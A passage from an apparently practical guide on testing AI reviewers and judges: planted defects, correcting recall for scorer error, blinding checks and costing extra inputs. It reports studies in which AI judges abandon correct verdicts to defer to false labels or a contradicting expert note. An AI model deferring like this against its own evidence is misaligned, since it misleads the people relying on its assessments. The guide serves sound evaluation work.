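A developer who uses staged disclosure can also test what happens when a label changes after the first verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models pairs of near-equivalent summaries with false labels, then revealed the true ones. The models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes quoting the texts and then score from those notes alone, they changed 5% to 22%. This supports recording the evidence before revealing more, but the models that wrote notes also called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

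### Plant defects that need different inputs

To test whether an input helps, the developer needs work with planted faults. Some faults should be visible in the work itself, and others only when the reviewer compares the work with the requirements, the conversation or any other input the developer is considering. If the input helps, the reviewer will catch more of the faults that depend on it. The visible faults show whether the input also distracts the reviewer, as in Farrag's test of drafting conversations. The test set also needs sound work, so that the developer can count unnecessary rejections.

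Another AI model, here called the scorer, often decides whether each review reported each fault, and it makes mistakes. To measure them, Farrag added findings known to describe a planted defect, and the scorers credited 3,362 of 3,384. Farrag also gave the scorers sham defects, which are descriptions of faults that nobody had planted, and they wrongly credited 26 of 2,256.

These two checks make it possible to correct the reviewer's recall:

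corrected recall = (p − f) / (s − f).

- p is the share of planted defects that the scorer says the reviewer found.
- s is the share of known matching findings that the scorer credits.
- f is the share of sham defects that the scorer wrongly credits.

The scorer credits a share s of the defects the reviewer found and a share f of those it missed. If the reviewer's true recall is r, then p = r × s + (1 − r) × f, and solving for r gives the correction formula. The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

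Suppose a scorer recognizes 90% of real matches, wrongly credits 10% of shams, and credits a blind reviewer with finding 60% of the planted defects. The corrected recall is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 62.5%. With scorers as accurate as Farrag's, the correction would hardly change the result.

The developer should measure s and f separately for each set of inputs. Suppose the same reviewer writes longer reports after seeing an extra file, and the scorer now credits it with 64% of the planted defects. With the old error rates, its corrected recall is 67.5%, so the file seems to help. But a longer report gives the scorer more chances to find a false match. If f has risen to 30%, the corrected recall is (0.64 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 57%, and the file has lowered recall. These numbers are invented, but when Farrag pooled the Google plugin's intermediate reports with its final one,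 the number of credited shams rose from 11 to 24 out of 282.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. Using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler also warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors in the other figures. If s is 0.35 and f is 0.25, a one-point error in p changes the corrected recall by ten points, and the developer needs a better scorer.

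The correction assumes that the scorer handles test findings and the reviewer's own findings equally well. Even a good scorer may not, because the reviewer's own findings may be vaguer. A credited sham also isn't always the scorer's mistake, since the reviewer may really have alleged a fault that isn't there. A person should check a sample of the matches.

### Ask the reviewer to guess what was hidden

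The developer also needs to know whether the blinding worked. The simplest check is to ask the reviewer to guess the hidden fact from a list and compare its success rate with chance. If two models each wrote half of 100 drafts, a reviewer guessing at random would usually name the right model between 40 and 60 times. At Google, reviewers often knew whose code they were reading even when the tool hid the name.

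An AI reviewer may recognize an author whom a human reviewer wouldn't. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a test in which language models and human researchers tried to pick the author of an anonymized text from a list of experts in closely related areas. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the researchers. So a journal's experience with human referees is a poor guide to how well the same anonymizing will work on a model.

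It is best to ask a separate copy of the reviewer, one that hasn't judged the work, to guess who wrote it. Asking the same copy before its verdict prompts it to think about the author while judging. If it is asked afterwards, the verdict can influence the guess, because a reviewer that rated a draft highly may name whichever model it considers better. The guesses would then match the verdicts even if the reviewer couldn't tell who wrote the drafts.

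A correct guess shows that the information leaked, but not that it changed the verdict. The developer can look for the source of the leak, such as a file path or a signature in a code comment, and remove it. A reviewer that guesses wrong may still be biased toward a familiar style.

### Why recall alone misleads

A developer who compares reviewers only by how many faults they catch may choose a worse one. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer, and Gemini could revise each rejected solution once. Tanveer tried three reviewers on the same solutions.

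| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (self-review) | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Self-review detected the most errors, but its 6-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between the two final accuracies could be. On these figures, d′ is about 1.5 for self-review and 2.2 for gpt-oss-20b, so self-review was stricter but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

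Self-review rejected 18 correct answers. Gemini kept 15 of them and changed three, all to wrong answers. If it had also changed the other 15 to wrong answers, final accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no review. A developer who looked only at the final answers would have seen three damaged solutions and might have thought the reviewer fairly safe, but a proposer that followed reviews more often could turn the same reviews into many more errors.

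Tanveer varied the reviewer, not what the reviewer saw, and tested only 100 problems with one proposer. A developer testing an input should still record the same counts. Besides recall, these are how much sound work the reviewer rejects and what happens to each piece of work after a rejection.

### Putting a price on one input

An input that changes verdicts will usually correct some and spoil others. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in AI judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an agent had completed its task. They added a note giving an expert's supposed verdict, which always contradicted the one the judge had reached without the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced these figures to 5% and 12%, so it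 prevented most of the harm but also removed more than half of the benefit.

Whether such a note improves accuracy depends on how often the judge is right when the two disagree. If the judge is right in a share q of the disagreements, the note does harm in 18% × q of them and helps in 30% × (1 − q). The two are equal when q is 62.5%, so if these rates held for real notes, showing them would help only when q was lower than that. With the warning, the break-even point is about 71%.

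This treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly, which they seldom are. The following example uses invented numbers throughout. A company reviews 1,000 code changes a month, of which 200 are faulty. It is considering whether to show its AI reviewer the comments from an earlier review, and its tests suggest these results:

| | Without the comments | With the comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
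| Faulty changes caught, out of 200 | 120 | 150 | +30 |
| Sound changes rejected, out of 800 | 40 | 72 | +32 |

A fault that gets through costs $500 to repair later. Rejecting a sound change wastes $100 of a programmer's time, and processing the comments costs $1 per review. The net value of showing them is

30 × $500 − 32 × $100 − 1,000 × $1 = $10,800 a month.

The answer depends heavily on how many changes are faulty. If only 20 in 1,000 were, the same reviewer would catch 3 more faults and reject about 39 more sound changes, and the company would lose about $3,400 a month. It would break even at a fault rate of about 6%. Test sets with planted defects contain far more faults than ordinary work does, so the company has to use its real fault rate in this calculation.

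Part of the gain may also come from extra strictness. If the reviewer gives scores that follow the bell curves used to calculate d′, the company could raise the pass mark until the blind reviewer also rejected 72 sound changes. The blind reviewer would then catch about 142 faulty ones. Adding the comments would catch only 8 more, worth $4,000, and processing them costs $1,000, so the comments themselves add about $3,000 a month. Eight faults is a small difference, and the company would need a large test to be confident that it is real.

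### Signs of showing too much or too little

Some problems show up in ordinary use, before anyone runs a full test. For example, a reviewer that flags almost nothing may be missing defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of customer transactions, warns that when a judge misses most defects, a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of how many there are.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
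|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes with the stated author, but the work is the same | Too much | Remove the label |
| The reviewer accepts more of everything, or rejects more of everything | Too much | Remove the new input and adjust the pass mark |
| The reviewer misses more visible faults after receiving another file | Too much | Send only the relevant part |
| The reviewer checks something correctly, then sides with an earlier opinion | Too much | Withhold the opinion until it has recorded a verdict |
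| Every run misses the same kind of planted fault | Too little | Supply whatever the work has to be compared with |
| The verdict stays the same when a requirement changes and the work no longer meets it | Too little | Check that the requirement reaches the reviewer |
| The reviewer complains about rules or facts that it was never shown | Too little | Supply the source, or take that check off its list |
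| The reviewer almost never objects | Possibly too little | Plant faults and see whether it finds them |
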